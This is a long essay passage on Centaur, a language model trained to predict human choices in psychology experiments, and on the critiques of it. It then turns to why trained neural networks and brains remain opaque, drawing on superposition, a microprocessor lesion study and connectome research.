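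The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice, given everything that has happened in the session so far. If it gave probability *p* to the choice the person made, its score for that choice is −ln *p*, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random between two options scores −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

They also tested the model on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101. One was a version of the two-step task, in which people choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then look for treasure there. Psych-101 includes the spaceship version, but the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. In another test, people chose repeatedly among three slot machines. Psych-101 includes tasks with two slot machines but none with exactly three. A third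 test covered logical reasoning, which is not in any Psych-101 experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison was somewhat unfair. Psychologists usually fit cognitive models to each person separately, but here each model used the same parameter values for everyone. For the task with three slot machines,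 the cognitive model even used values fitted to a task with two.

### What Centaur's authors claim

Binz and colleagues call Centaur "a foundation model of human cognition", but they don't claim it is a theory. They regard a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of the mind, and leave the next step to future research. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. Helmholtz Munich, the lead researchers' institute, still claimed more than the published paper did. Its announcement, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, said that psychologists had previously had to choose between explaining how people think and predicting what they do, and that Centaur combined both.

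The paper claims that Centaur can help psychologists develop theories, and it includes an example. In an experiment by other researchers, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, liked them. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product that more experts like and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the three in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra adjustable numbers, where lower is better.

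The researchers then looked at the ten choices for which Centaur most outperformed the rule. In these cases, people had chosen the product that fewer experts liked, because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend of two sets of weights:

- equal weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, which simply count the experts in favour;
- weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, with which the best expert outweighs the other three together.

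Suppose someone's blend is 30% the first set and 70% the second. The four experts then have weights of about 1, 0.65, 0.48 and 0.39. If only the best expert likes product A and only the two worst like product B, A wins by 1 to 0.86. If the second-best expert also likes B, B wins by 1.51 to 1. This blended rule, which fits on one line, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

Centaur showed that the ten choices were predictable, which meant that the first rule was missing something, but the researchers, not Centaur, worked out what. They seem to have scored the new rule on the same people whose choices had suggested it, so it still needs to be tested on others. Even a good fit to those people's choices wouldn't prove that people add up weights in their heads.

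### Taking the task away

Several critics suspected that Centaur's predictions depended little on the experiments themselves. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform cognitive models even when the text didn't describe any task, apparently by using patterns in people's earlier choices. When they removed those earlier choices, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models on other tasks.

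Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the choices. It always did best with the original text, so it was using some of the missing information, but Liu and Ding concluded that it relied on superficial patterns and didn't really understand instructions.

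The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur had to predict what a particular woman had done, and the record showed that she had pressed other keys as well as J. A person trying to predict her next choice would have ignored the instruction too. The result does matter to anyone who wants to try out a new experiment on Centaur before recruiting people, because Centaur's predictions would then need to depend on the instructions.

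The success with choices alone is more troubling. People repeat themselves and alternate, so their past choices help predict their next ones. But psychologists built the cognitive models to describe how people learn from the trees and the points. If Centaur beats those models by picking up key-pressing habits, its better predictions show little about that learning.

Binz and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to these two critiques, but their original paper includes a relevant test. It draws on a study in which people predicted the moves of either a human or an artificial player in simple economic games. The artificial player's moves had the same overall statistics as the human's. Centaur predicted 64% of the human responses but only 35% of the artificial ones, as expected if it had learned something specific to people. This suggests that it had learned more than simple frequencies,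 although it doesn't show what else it learned.

### Letting Centaur choose for itself

A model can also predict a person's choices well without producing a believable series of choices. Suppose a woman chooses one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses another for the remaining 45 turns. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices, but a simulated player following this rule would never switch machines.

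Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task like this. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swapped after 50 turns. In some runs, Centaur stuck with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama was worse at predicting each choice, but it adapted to the swap more convincingly when it played by itself. Centaur and Llama were predicting choices that the researchers had generated with a standard learning model, not choices made by people. After each reward *r*, the learning model adjusts its estimate *V* of a machine's value by *α*(*r* − *V*), where *α* is a learning rate.

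Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with people on two other tasks. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, which then changes without warning. Centaur hadn't trained on this test, and it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. In the horizon task, people get either one or six free choices between two slot machines, and they explore more when they have six. The researchers found that Centaur did not reproduce this difference.

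Binz and colleagues had given the opposite impression of the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine as its turns ran out, whereas Binz and colleagues compared average earnings and a number representing how much a player values information. Two players can earn the same average with different strategies, but the groups still seem to disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do.

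This criticism would hold even if Centaur did not have to explain anything. Namazova and colleagues compare it with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately without modelling how they fold. They think an opaque simulation of people would be just as useful, as long as it behaved like real people.

### What a theory would rule out

Most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, gave Centaur longer lists and reported that it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly (Bowers, 2025). He also found that it could respond accurately in one millisecond if asked to, which is far too fast for human nerves.

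Centaur had predicted people's performance well on a memory test of this kind because the people in the dataset had limited memory and Centaur learned what they tend to do. But Centaur receives the whole list as text and can copy it. A theory of short-term memory should predict what happens when an experimenter changes the length of the list, including to lengths nobody has tried. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that they wouldn't have learned much about memory even if Centaur had failed the way people do.

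Orr and colleagues develop this last point by contrasting Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two computer models of the mind whose designers specify the memories and processes they contain, so some behaviour would count against them. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to recall an event more easily just because more time has passed. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn to predict even that, if someone trained it on data from creatures whose memory worked that way. They call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". Green had similarly complained that connectionist networks were too flexible to be refuted.

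They also say that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its dataset. That figure includes Llama's original weights, which training didn't change. The parameters added in training come to about ten per choice, and Centaur had to predict the choices of people it had never seen, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. Their main argument doesn't depend on the parameter count. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, makes that argument with a simpler example in an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. A calculator predicts what someone good at arithmetic will answer, but we wouldn't study a calculator to find out how people add.

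Suppose a spaceship in the two-step task takes a woman to a planet it rarely visits, and she finds treasure there. She might choose the same ship again because it led to treasure, or the other ship because it usually goes to that planet. Psychologists call the second strategy model-based, since it uses a model of where the ships go. Centaur, playing by itself, produced the same mixture of the two strategies as people, but that doesn't show how it chooses. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) found no explicit mechanism in Centaur for evaluating the ships in the model-based way. That isn't conclusive, because a network can learn a procedure that nobody wrote into it. Someone would have to look inside Centaur to find out, which Binz and colleagues list as future work.

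### Smaller models and a ceiling for theories

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) investigated what Centaur's size contributes and what information such models use. They trained 14 language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on Psych-101.

Model size hardly affected how well models predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments. Eight comparable models scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and the researchers' own copy of Centaur scored 0.524. These scores are averaged over experiments, so they don't match Centaur's 0.44. Training on Psych-101 improved the eight models by 0.188 on average, while increasing model size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights improved the score by only 0.019. With larger grids of new numbers, even a model with 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur.

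Size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside Psych-101, where the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 and the larger ones did better. Only three of the 14 models beat the best model that hadn't trained on Psych-101. So most of what they had learned about people didn't carry over well to unfamiliar experiments.

Oh and Gobet then removed information in stages from the text of 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

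*R* = (ln *k* − score with information removed) / (ln *k* − original score)

Here *k* is the number of options, and guessing gives a score of ln *k*. With two options, if removing the instructions worsens a score from 0.44 to 0.48, *R* is (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44), or about 0.84.

| Text given to the model | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague descriptions, such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
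| Past choices only | −0.26 |

This supports Liu and Ding's finding that the instructions aren't very important, but not the suspicion that models like Centaur ignore the task. About three quarters of the total loss came from hiding what people saw and what happened after they chose. Xie and Zhu's result for past choices alone held on two tasks, but not on average. The negative figures should be read with caution, because some of the loss may come from the strangeness of the altered text rather than the missing information. A model that only lacked information could score zero by guessing, so a model that scores below zero is being misled, probably because its training never included such text.

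The researchers also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, and shuffling barely changed the predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling changed the predictions more. The models had apparently learned when order matters.

Oh and Gobet still say that their models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They propose using the models as a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well anyone could predict behaviour in an experiment, given that people are partly random. If a theory scores 0.56 and a model scores 0.44, where lower is better, the theory has missed something predictable. A psychologist can see where by comparing the two choice by choice. In research that Oh and Gobet cite, Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves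 in a game similar to noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four in a row. The comparison exposed systematic failures in an existing theory of how players plan ahead.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a better model might always predict more. A theory that matches the best available model may still miss a pattern that the model also misses. If the theory predicts less than the model, the pattern it misses might be irrelevant to the theory, such as a habit of pressing the same key twice. Psychologists can use the ceiling to decide where to look, but they still have to judge whether what they find is interesting. Oh and Gobet also trust the ceiling only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

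### From matching behaviour to explaining it

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, set out a procedure for deciding when a match with human behaviour is informative. It has four stages:

1. Translate the experiment into a form the model can take, while preserving the contrasts that make it a good test.
2. State which feature of the model's output corresponds to which human measurement.
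3. Compare the model with people, especially on the cases where rival theories disagree.
4. Compare different models, or altered versions of one model, to find out which features produce the match.

The second stage helps explain a dispute over how fast Centaur responds. Binz and colleagues assumed that people take longer when Centaur's predictions are more evenly spread over the options. A statistical model built on that assumption accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times when it used Centaur, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. Bowers says that Centaur is terrible at predicting response times, and cites the accurate responses in one millisecond. The two sides rely on different links between the model and people. Centaur's uncertainty may be a good guide to how long people take, even if Centaur has no delays of its own.

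Most arguments about Centaur concern the third stage. Oh and Gobet's experiments belong to the fourth because they varied the size of the model and the information it received. Their results show what a model needs to predict people's choices, but not the steps it takes to predict them.

Shah and colleagues call this problem mechanistic opacity. They attribute it to multiple realizability, and add that the parts of a language model don't correspond neatly to things like working memory. They suggest looking inside a model for something that corresponds to a process in a psychological theory, then removing or altering it. Researchers have developed several methods for finding such processes in language models. If the change disrupts the model's human-like behaviour in the way the theory predicts, that is some evidence that the model works as the theory describes. But it would take further experiments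 on people to show that they work the same way.

### Networks with one to four units

Li Ji-An and Marcelo Mattar, who also worked on Centaur, took a different approach with Marcus Benna in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. In a recurrent network, the hidden units' activity on one trial feeds into the next, which gives the network a memory. Networks with only one to four units often predicted choices better than the standard cognitive models, and about as well as much larger networks.

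A network with one unit stores all its information about the past in a single number. When an animal chooses between a left and a right option, we can treat that number as the strength of the animal's preference for the left one. The researchers could then graph how much the preference changes after each kind of outcome, depending on how strong it already was.

Suppose an animal's preference runs from 0 to 1, and each reward on the left moves it a fifth of the way towards 1. A preference of 0 rises by 0.2, one of 0.5 by 0.1, and one of 0.9 by 0.02. Plotted against the starting preference, these increases form a straight line. Many standard models assume a fixed learning rate like this, but a trained network can produce a curve. Ji-An and colleagues found curves, which meant that an animal's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was. Its tendency to repeat a choice regardless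 of reward could also depend on the strength of its preference. The researchers could describe these strategies in words and compare them directly with existing theories.

The tasks were much simpler than most real-life decisions, and such a graph becomes harder to read with every added unit. The graph also describes a strategy without showing which neurons carry it out. But neuroscientists can look for brain activity that follows the same curve, and psychologists can arrange rewards so that a fixed learning rate and a variable one lead to different choices.

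A large predictive model can be hard to learn from, even for someone who can look inside it. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) discusses research by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained models to predict the orbits of planets. The models' predictions were accurate, but the researchers didn't find Newton's mechanics when they examined what the models had learned. Similarly, someone might discover exactly how Centaur predicts people's choices and find that it doesn't use any strategy that people use.

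A model's value as an explanation therefore depends on whether it leads researchers to a claim about people that they can test without it. The blended rule for trusting experts does this. It implies that the best expert can outweigh the two worst but may be outweighed if the second-best sides with them, and a psychologist can check this with new volunteers. If they choose differently, she will know to change the weights or give up the idea that people blend the two strategies. If Centaur had made the same prediction and been wrong, she could train it on the new choices, but she wouldn't know which idea about people to correct.

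## Why are trained networks opaque when every weight can be read, and are brains opaque in the same way?

Nobody knows how Centaur predicts what people will do, even though anyone can download it and read all 70 billion of its weights. Together with the text of a session, those weights determine the probability it gives to each possible next choice. If a program then picks a choice at random using those probabilities, rerunning it with the same random numbers will give the same choice. Getting exactly the same output also requires adding numbers in the same order, because computers round them and the order can slightly change the result.

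Trained networks are a useful test case because we can inspect everything their output depends on. Neuroscientists don't know the exact physical basis of a pain or a memory, so they can hope that finding it will make the explanation obvious. For a network, we already have that information, and we still don't have an explanation.

*Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity*, a 2020 talk for the British research network AI3SD, points out that the opacity of trained networks is puzzling because many philosophers think neuroscientists explain something by describing its mechanism, and a network's designers have complete access to its mechanism.

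Anyone who has a trained network's weights can list every unit, what it does with its inputs and where it sends its output. For the three-neuron circuit, this list takes a few lines, and the rule "at least two" is easy to work out from it. For Centaur, reading one weight per second would take more than 2,200 years, and the reader would then be no better off than the owner of the thirty-neuron table. The reader needs a description with far fewer parts, such as "this group of units keeps track of how often each slot machine has paid".

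### Opaque to whom, and about what?

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" (quoted in Buijsman and Durán 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*). It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) builds on this definition and argues that the weights are not what many people need to know. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan wants to know whether her income or her address made the difference, and a printout of the weights won't show her that.

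Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, as Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. The first is secrecy. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders can't inspect it because it is proprietary, although its documentation suggests it isn't especially complicated. The second is lack of skill. If the company published the formula, a judge who had never studied statistics might still not follow it, but a course would help. The third is scale and complexity, which neither publication nor a course would remove. For example, Centaur's own creators can't follow its calculations.

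Complexity can make a system opaque even if nobody trained it. Doboszewski and Elder argue that the most troubling opacity in black hole imaging comes from simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Physicists know the equations in these simulations but don't fully understand why the simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others.

Florian Boge separates opacity about *what* a network has learned from opacity about *how* it learned it. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example of the first kind. A network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using something non-medical in them, such as a mark that one hospital adds, and its makers may not notice until the network fails elsewhere. Even if they then find out that it relied on the mark, they may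 not know why training led it to the mark instead of the tumour.

A network can also be uninformative because nobody has shown that the pattern it uses corresponds to anything in the world. Emily Sullivan calls this link uncertainty. One of her examples is a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can add to what they understand even though they can't follow its calculations. Green's historian had no such evidence, so he could have worked out exactly what each of his 72 hidden units did and still not known whether any of them matched a cause of revolutions.

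Sullivan thinks this missing link limits understanding more than the network's complexity does. But the two problems are hard to separate in practice. Buijsman and Durán report an argument by Srećković and colleagues that if scientists can't tell which correlations a network uses, they can't design experiments to test whether those correlations reflect causes. This was less of a problem for the dermatologists, who had most of the link before they had the network.

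### What nobody knows about training

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes training as transparent and only the trained network as opaque. Students in a first course often write their own version of backpropagation, the procedure used in training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that training is opaque too. They use "learning opacity" to mean that researchers don't understand how the weights change during training or the surprising things that happen in the process. One example is grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts getting new ones right.

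A network with two weights shows how someone can know the rule without knowing what it will do. The network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and we train it to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the squared error is (1 − *w*₁*w*₂)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each round of training changes the weights as follows:

- *w*₁ changes by 0.2 × (1 − *w*₁*w*₂) × *w*₂
- *w*₂ changes by 0.2 × (1 − *w*₁*w*₂) × *w*₁

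If both weights start at 0.1, they climb towards 1. If both start at −0.1, they fall towards −1, and the network works just as well because −1 × −1 = 1. If both start at 0, neither changes, so the network learns nothing. Each weight's step also depends on the other weight. When *w*₁ is 0.5, it rises by 0.1 if *w*₂ is 1, but by only 0.019 if *w*₂ is 0.1.

Stein and Raidl find the same sensitivity and feedback in real networks, where an update to one weight can depend on millions of others. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task with one spread of random starting weights and failed with another. In a second experiment, the choice of spread changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points.

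Stein and Raidl add that training is sensitive to the data. The order of the examples can matter, as when a network learns to recognise shapes better if it sees simple ones first. Tiny changes to one example can matter too. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered a single training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that even experts often can't foresee what a change in the data will do. But the effect in Koh and Liang's experiment was predictable, because they found their alteration by calculating how much each training image influenced the network's answers.

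Ecologists have a related problem predicting the size of wild animal populations. A simple model gives next year's population as 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is this year's population as a fraction of some maximum. A population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.53 ten years later, while one that starts at 0.52 is at nearly 1.00. Nobody can count wild animals accurately enough to tell those two starting sizes apart. A network researcher can record the starting weights exactly and rerun the training as often as she likes, but she still can't say even roughly what a new set-up will do before she tries it.

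Since networks couldn't learn as they do without this sensitivity and feedback, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. They say that hopes of reducing it, other than by building simpler systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream". That seems too pessimistic, because broad patterns can sometimes be explained even when the details can't be predicted. A forecaster can't predict the rain three months from now, but she can explain why summers are warmer than winters. Similarly, NETtalk's weights came out differently each time it was trained, but it grouped letters and sounds in much the same way. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that finding the right level of coarse-graining may be promising.

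*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) claims that any system based on neural networks is opaque both in practice and in principle, and cites Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025) in support. This is false as a claim about all networks, because the three-neuron circuit and the one-unit networks that Ji-An and colleagues trained on animals' choices aren't opaque. For large networks, "in principle" could mean that no human could keep all the weights in mind, which is true. It could also mean that no shorter description would explain what the network does, but nobody has shown that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

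### More features than units

Someone who wants a shorter description might start by finding out what each unit responds to. But a unit can respond to a combination of things that nobody would deliberately group together. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one possible cause in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They proposed that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of activations. Here is how two units could represent three features:

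| Feature in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a car, the next layer multiplies unit 1's activation by −0.5 and unit 2's by 0.87, adds the results and changes a negative total to zero. It checks for cats and trees in the same way, using their rows. If the picture contains only a cat, the cat check gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which becomes zero. So two units can handle three features without mistakes, as long as only one feature is present.

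If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The checks for cat and car then give only 0.5 each, though the check for tree still gives zero. If all three appear, the activations cancel out, leaving the same result as an empty picture. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small networks. A network with two units represented only two features when the features were common, but could represent five when they were rare, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

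Randomly chosen combinations of units overlap less in larger networks. With 1,000 units, two such combinations typically overlap by only about 3%, so a network could represent far more than 1,000 features with little interference.

Superposition makes it misleading to study units one at a time. An experimenter who switched off unit 2 would find that the network still recognised cats but could no longer tell cars from trees. She might conclude that unit 2 was for cars and trees, although unit 1 also helps to represent both. Green's question about what unit 123 is for may likewise have no single answer, even if the network represents definite features.

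Superposition may not explain every such unit. Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2023 that training can assign two unrelated features to one unit by accident, even when the network has units to spare. And neurons in brains can be just as mixed. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys responded to combinations of what the animals had seen and what they had to do. (Researchers have since had some success in separating the features in trained networks.)

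### Neuroscience on a computer chip

According to *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), many methods for studying trained networks are inspired by cognitive science or copied directly from it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether such methods work on a system that people already understand.

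Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a slightly different version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it and record every transistor while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treating each game as a behaviour.

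Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start:

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One or two games failed | 385 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

Some transistors were needed for only one game, but no part of the chip is specifically for *Donkey Kong*, which is a program stored outside the processor. A neuroscientist might mistakenly label a transistor the "*Donkey Kong* transistor" when it belongs to the circuit for an instruction that the other two games didn't use while starting up.

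Other methods gave similar results. Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a certain brightness or angle. They found some, although these had no direct role in controlling brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms that resembled those in brain recordings. Searching for a few patterns underlying the activity of many transistors worked better, since some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

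An engineer would explain the chip by dividing it into blocks that hold numbers, do arithmetic, or fetch and decode instructions. Each block is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. None of the analyses recovered this organisation, even though Jonas and Kording had perfect data on every transistor.

A brain isn't much like a 6502. People lose neurons all the time without collapsing, whereas nearly half of the chip's transistors were essential to every game. Neuroscientists also design tasks to separate one explanation from another, while Jonas and Kording only watched three games run. Their experiment does show that several standard analyses can give tidy, plausible results about a system without revealing how it works, but because of these differences it doesn't show that neuroscientists can't understand brains.

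A large system seems to become opaque when nobody knows how to divide it up, not just because it has many parts. *Epistemic opacity* (Schoeman, 2025) proposes that we are starting to find networks hard to understand in much the same way as brains, and that this may be an emergent feature of complex systems rather than a fault. But some modern chips have more than 100 billion transistors, and engineers understand them well. No engineer follows every transistor, but each block has a specification, so engineers can usually ignore what is inside it.

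Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, reach a similar conclusion about networks that cognitive scientists use as models of the brain. They argue that these networks are opaque for lack of a suitable theory rather than by nature. Cognitive scientists expect to find computations and representations in them, can't match these to groups of units, and have no other theory to use. Faries and Raja recommend ecological psychology, which studies the information that an animal's surroundings offer for guiding its actions. Engineers understand the chip because they have the right theory, which supports Faries and Raja's general point. But the chip doesn't support giving up on computation, because computation is what Jonas and Kording's analyses failed to find.

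### What wiring diagrams explain

Neuroscientists have had a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, for one animal since 1986. John White and colleagues spent more than a decade tracing the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* through thousands of electron microscope images. (The simulated worms described earlier used counts of the synapses in this animal.)

The diagram soon helped explain a simple behaviour. A worm backs away when touched on the head and moves forward when touched on the tail. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the diagram to find possible routes from the touch-sensitive neurons to the muscles. They then killed individual neurons with a laser to see which ones the worm needed to respond, and arrived at a mechanism that fits on half a page.

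But the diagram doesn't show most of what the worm's neurons will do. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release molecules that travel outside synapses and can affect neurons they have no visible connection to.

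Wiring diagrams leave out other facts that matter, such as thresholds. If we lowered the output neuron's threshold in the three-neuron circuit from 2 to 1, it would fire when any of the three neurons did, and if we raised it to 3, only when all three did. The wiring diagram would be the same in every case.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in larger simulated networks in 2025. They gave two networks the same wiring but different properties for individual neurons, then trained one to reproduce the activity of the other. The wiring often did little to narrow down how the rest of the network would behave. But also recording from a small number of neurons could be enough to predict the others accurately. That is encouraging for neuroscientists, who can record from some neurons in a living animal but rarely from all of them.

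The fruit fly provides the most impressive successes so far. In 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published a connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple equation. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation predicted which other neurons would help the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the predictions. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system, trained the unknown properties so that the network could detect motion, and found that its units behaved much as 26 earlier studies of real neurons had reported.

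Researchers extended these maps beyond the brain in 2025. Alexander Bates and colleagues mapped the brain and nerve cord (roughly equivalent to our spinal cord) of a single female fly. They found that the neurons controlling a body part are influenced most strongly by sensors in the same part, and that longer connections link these local loops. Stuart Berg and colleagues mapped the same organs in a male, with 166,691 neurons. They compared its central brain with a female's and found that neurons specific to one sex, or clearly different between the sexes, made up about 5% of the male's neurons and 2% of the female's. Neuroscientists can now look among these neurons for the causes of differences in courtship, for example, but they still have to find out what the neurons do.

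A wiring diagram did help explain the fly's sense of direction. A ring of neurons acts as a compass. A patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, because other neurons have connections that push it one step clockwise or anticlockwise. Theorists had proposed circuits of this kind for rats in the 1990s. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw the moving patch in flies in 2015, and later wiring diagrams showed the kind of connections the theory required. Without the theory, the ring would have been much harder to pick out among more than 100,000 neurons.

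Some philosophers suggest that the weights themselves could be the explanation. In a passage that Buijsman and Durán quote, Gualtiero Piccinini says a set of weights explains a capacity if the system has the capacity because it operates according to those weights. Ezequiel López-Rubio goes further, saying that "the mind is the set of synaptic weights of the brain". Even if he is right, neuroscientists with a complete list of a person's synaptic weights would be in roughly the same position as Centaur's creators are now. They could predict what the system would do by running it, but they would still have to work out how it did it.

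### How the opacity of brains differs

Human brains are opaque for now partly because so much of the data is missing, whereas the owner of a trained network has all its weights. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. In April 2025, the MICrONS collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex that contained about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample.

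A network is also easier to experiment on than a brain. A researcher can run it twice on the same input, changing one unit the second time, and be sure that any difference in the output comes from that change. She can undo the change and try thousands of others. A neuroscientist can't repeat a trial on an identical brain, because the animal has learned something or got tired in the meantime. If she destroys a neuron, others may compensate, and she can't put it back. Superposition still makes it hard to know which combination of units to change in a network, but a wrong guess does no lasting damage.

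A network's designers know what they trained it to do. Centaur, for example, predicts people's choices well because its designers trained it to. But they can't tell from the objective alone which method a network learned, as with the network that relied on a hospital's mark. Nobody wrote down an objective for the brain. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but it didn't score each thought or movement. Neuroscientists know something about how animals learn from rewards. Some neurons that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the difference *r* − *V* in the learning model described earlier. But nobody knows whether the brain as a whole learns by improving any single score.

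Buijsman and Durán list several differences between brains and artificial networks that López-Rubio acknowledges, including that real neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones, that brains have a less tidy structure, and that backpropagation is an unrealistic account of how brains learn. Networks also make mistakes that people don't. For example, changing a few pixels can make an image-recognition network label a panda as a gibbon. A researcher who has worked out how a network recognises pandas therefore can't assume that people do it the same way.

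Felt experience raises another question about brains. Suppose neuroscientists found the right way to divide up the brain and could explain every word and movement of a man with toothache. His behaviour would no longer be opaque to them, but many philosophers think they still couldn't explain why his state hurts, a problem known as the explanatory gap. Whether the same question arises for a network is disputed. It doesn't if Lerchner is right that running a program can't produce experience, but it might if experience depends on a system's causal organisation.

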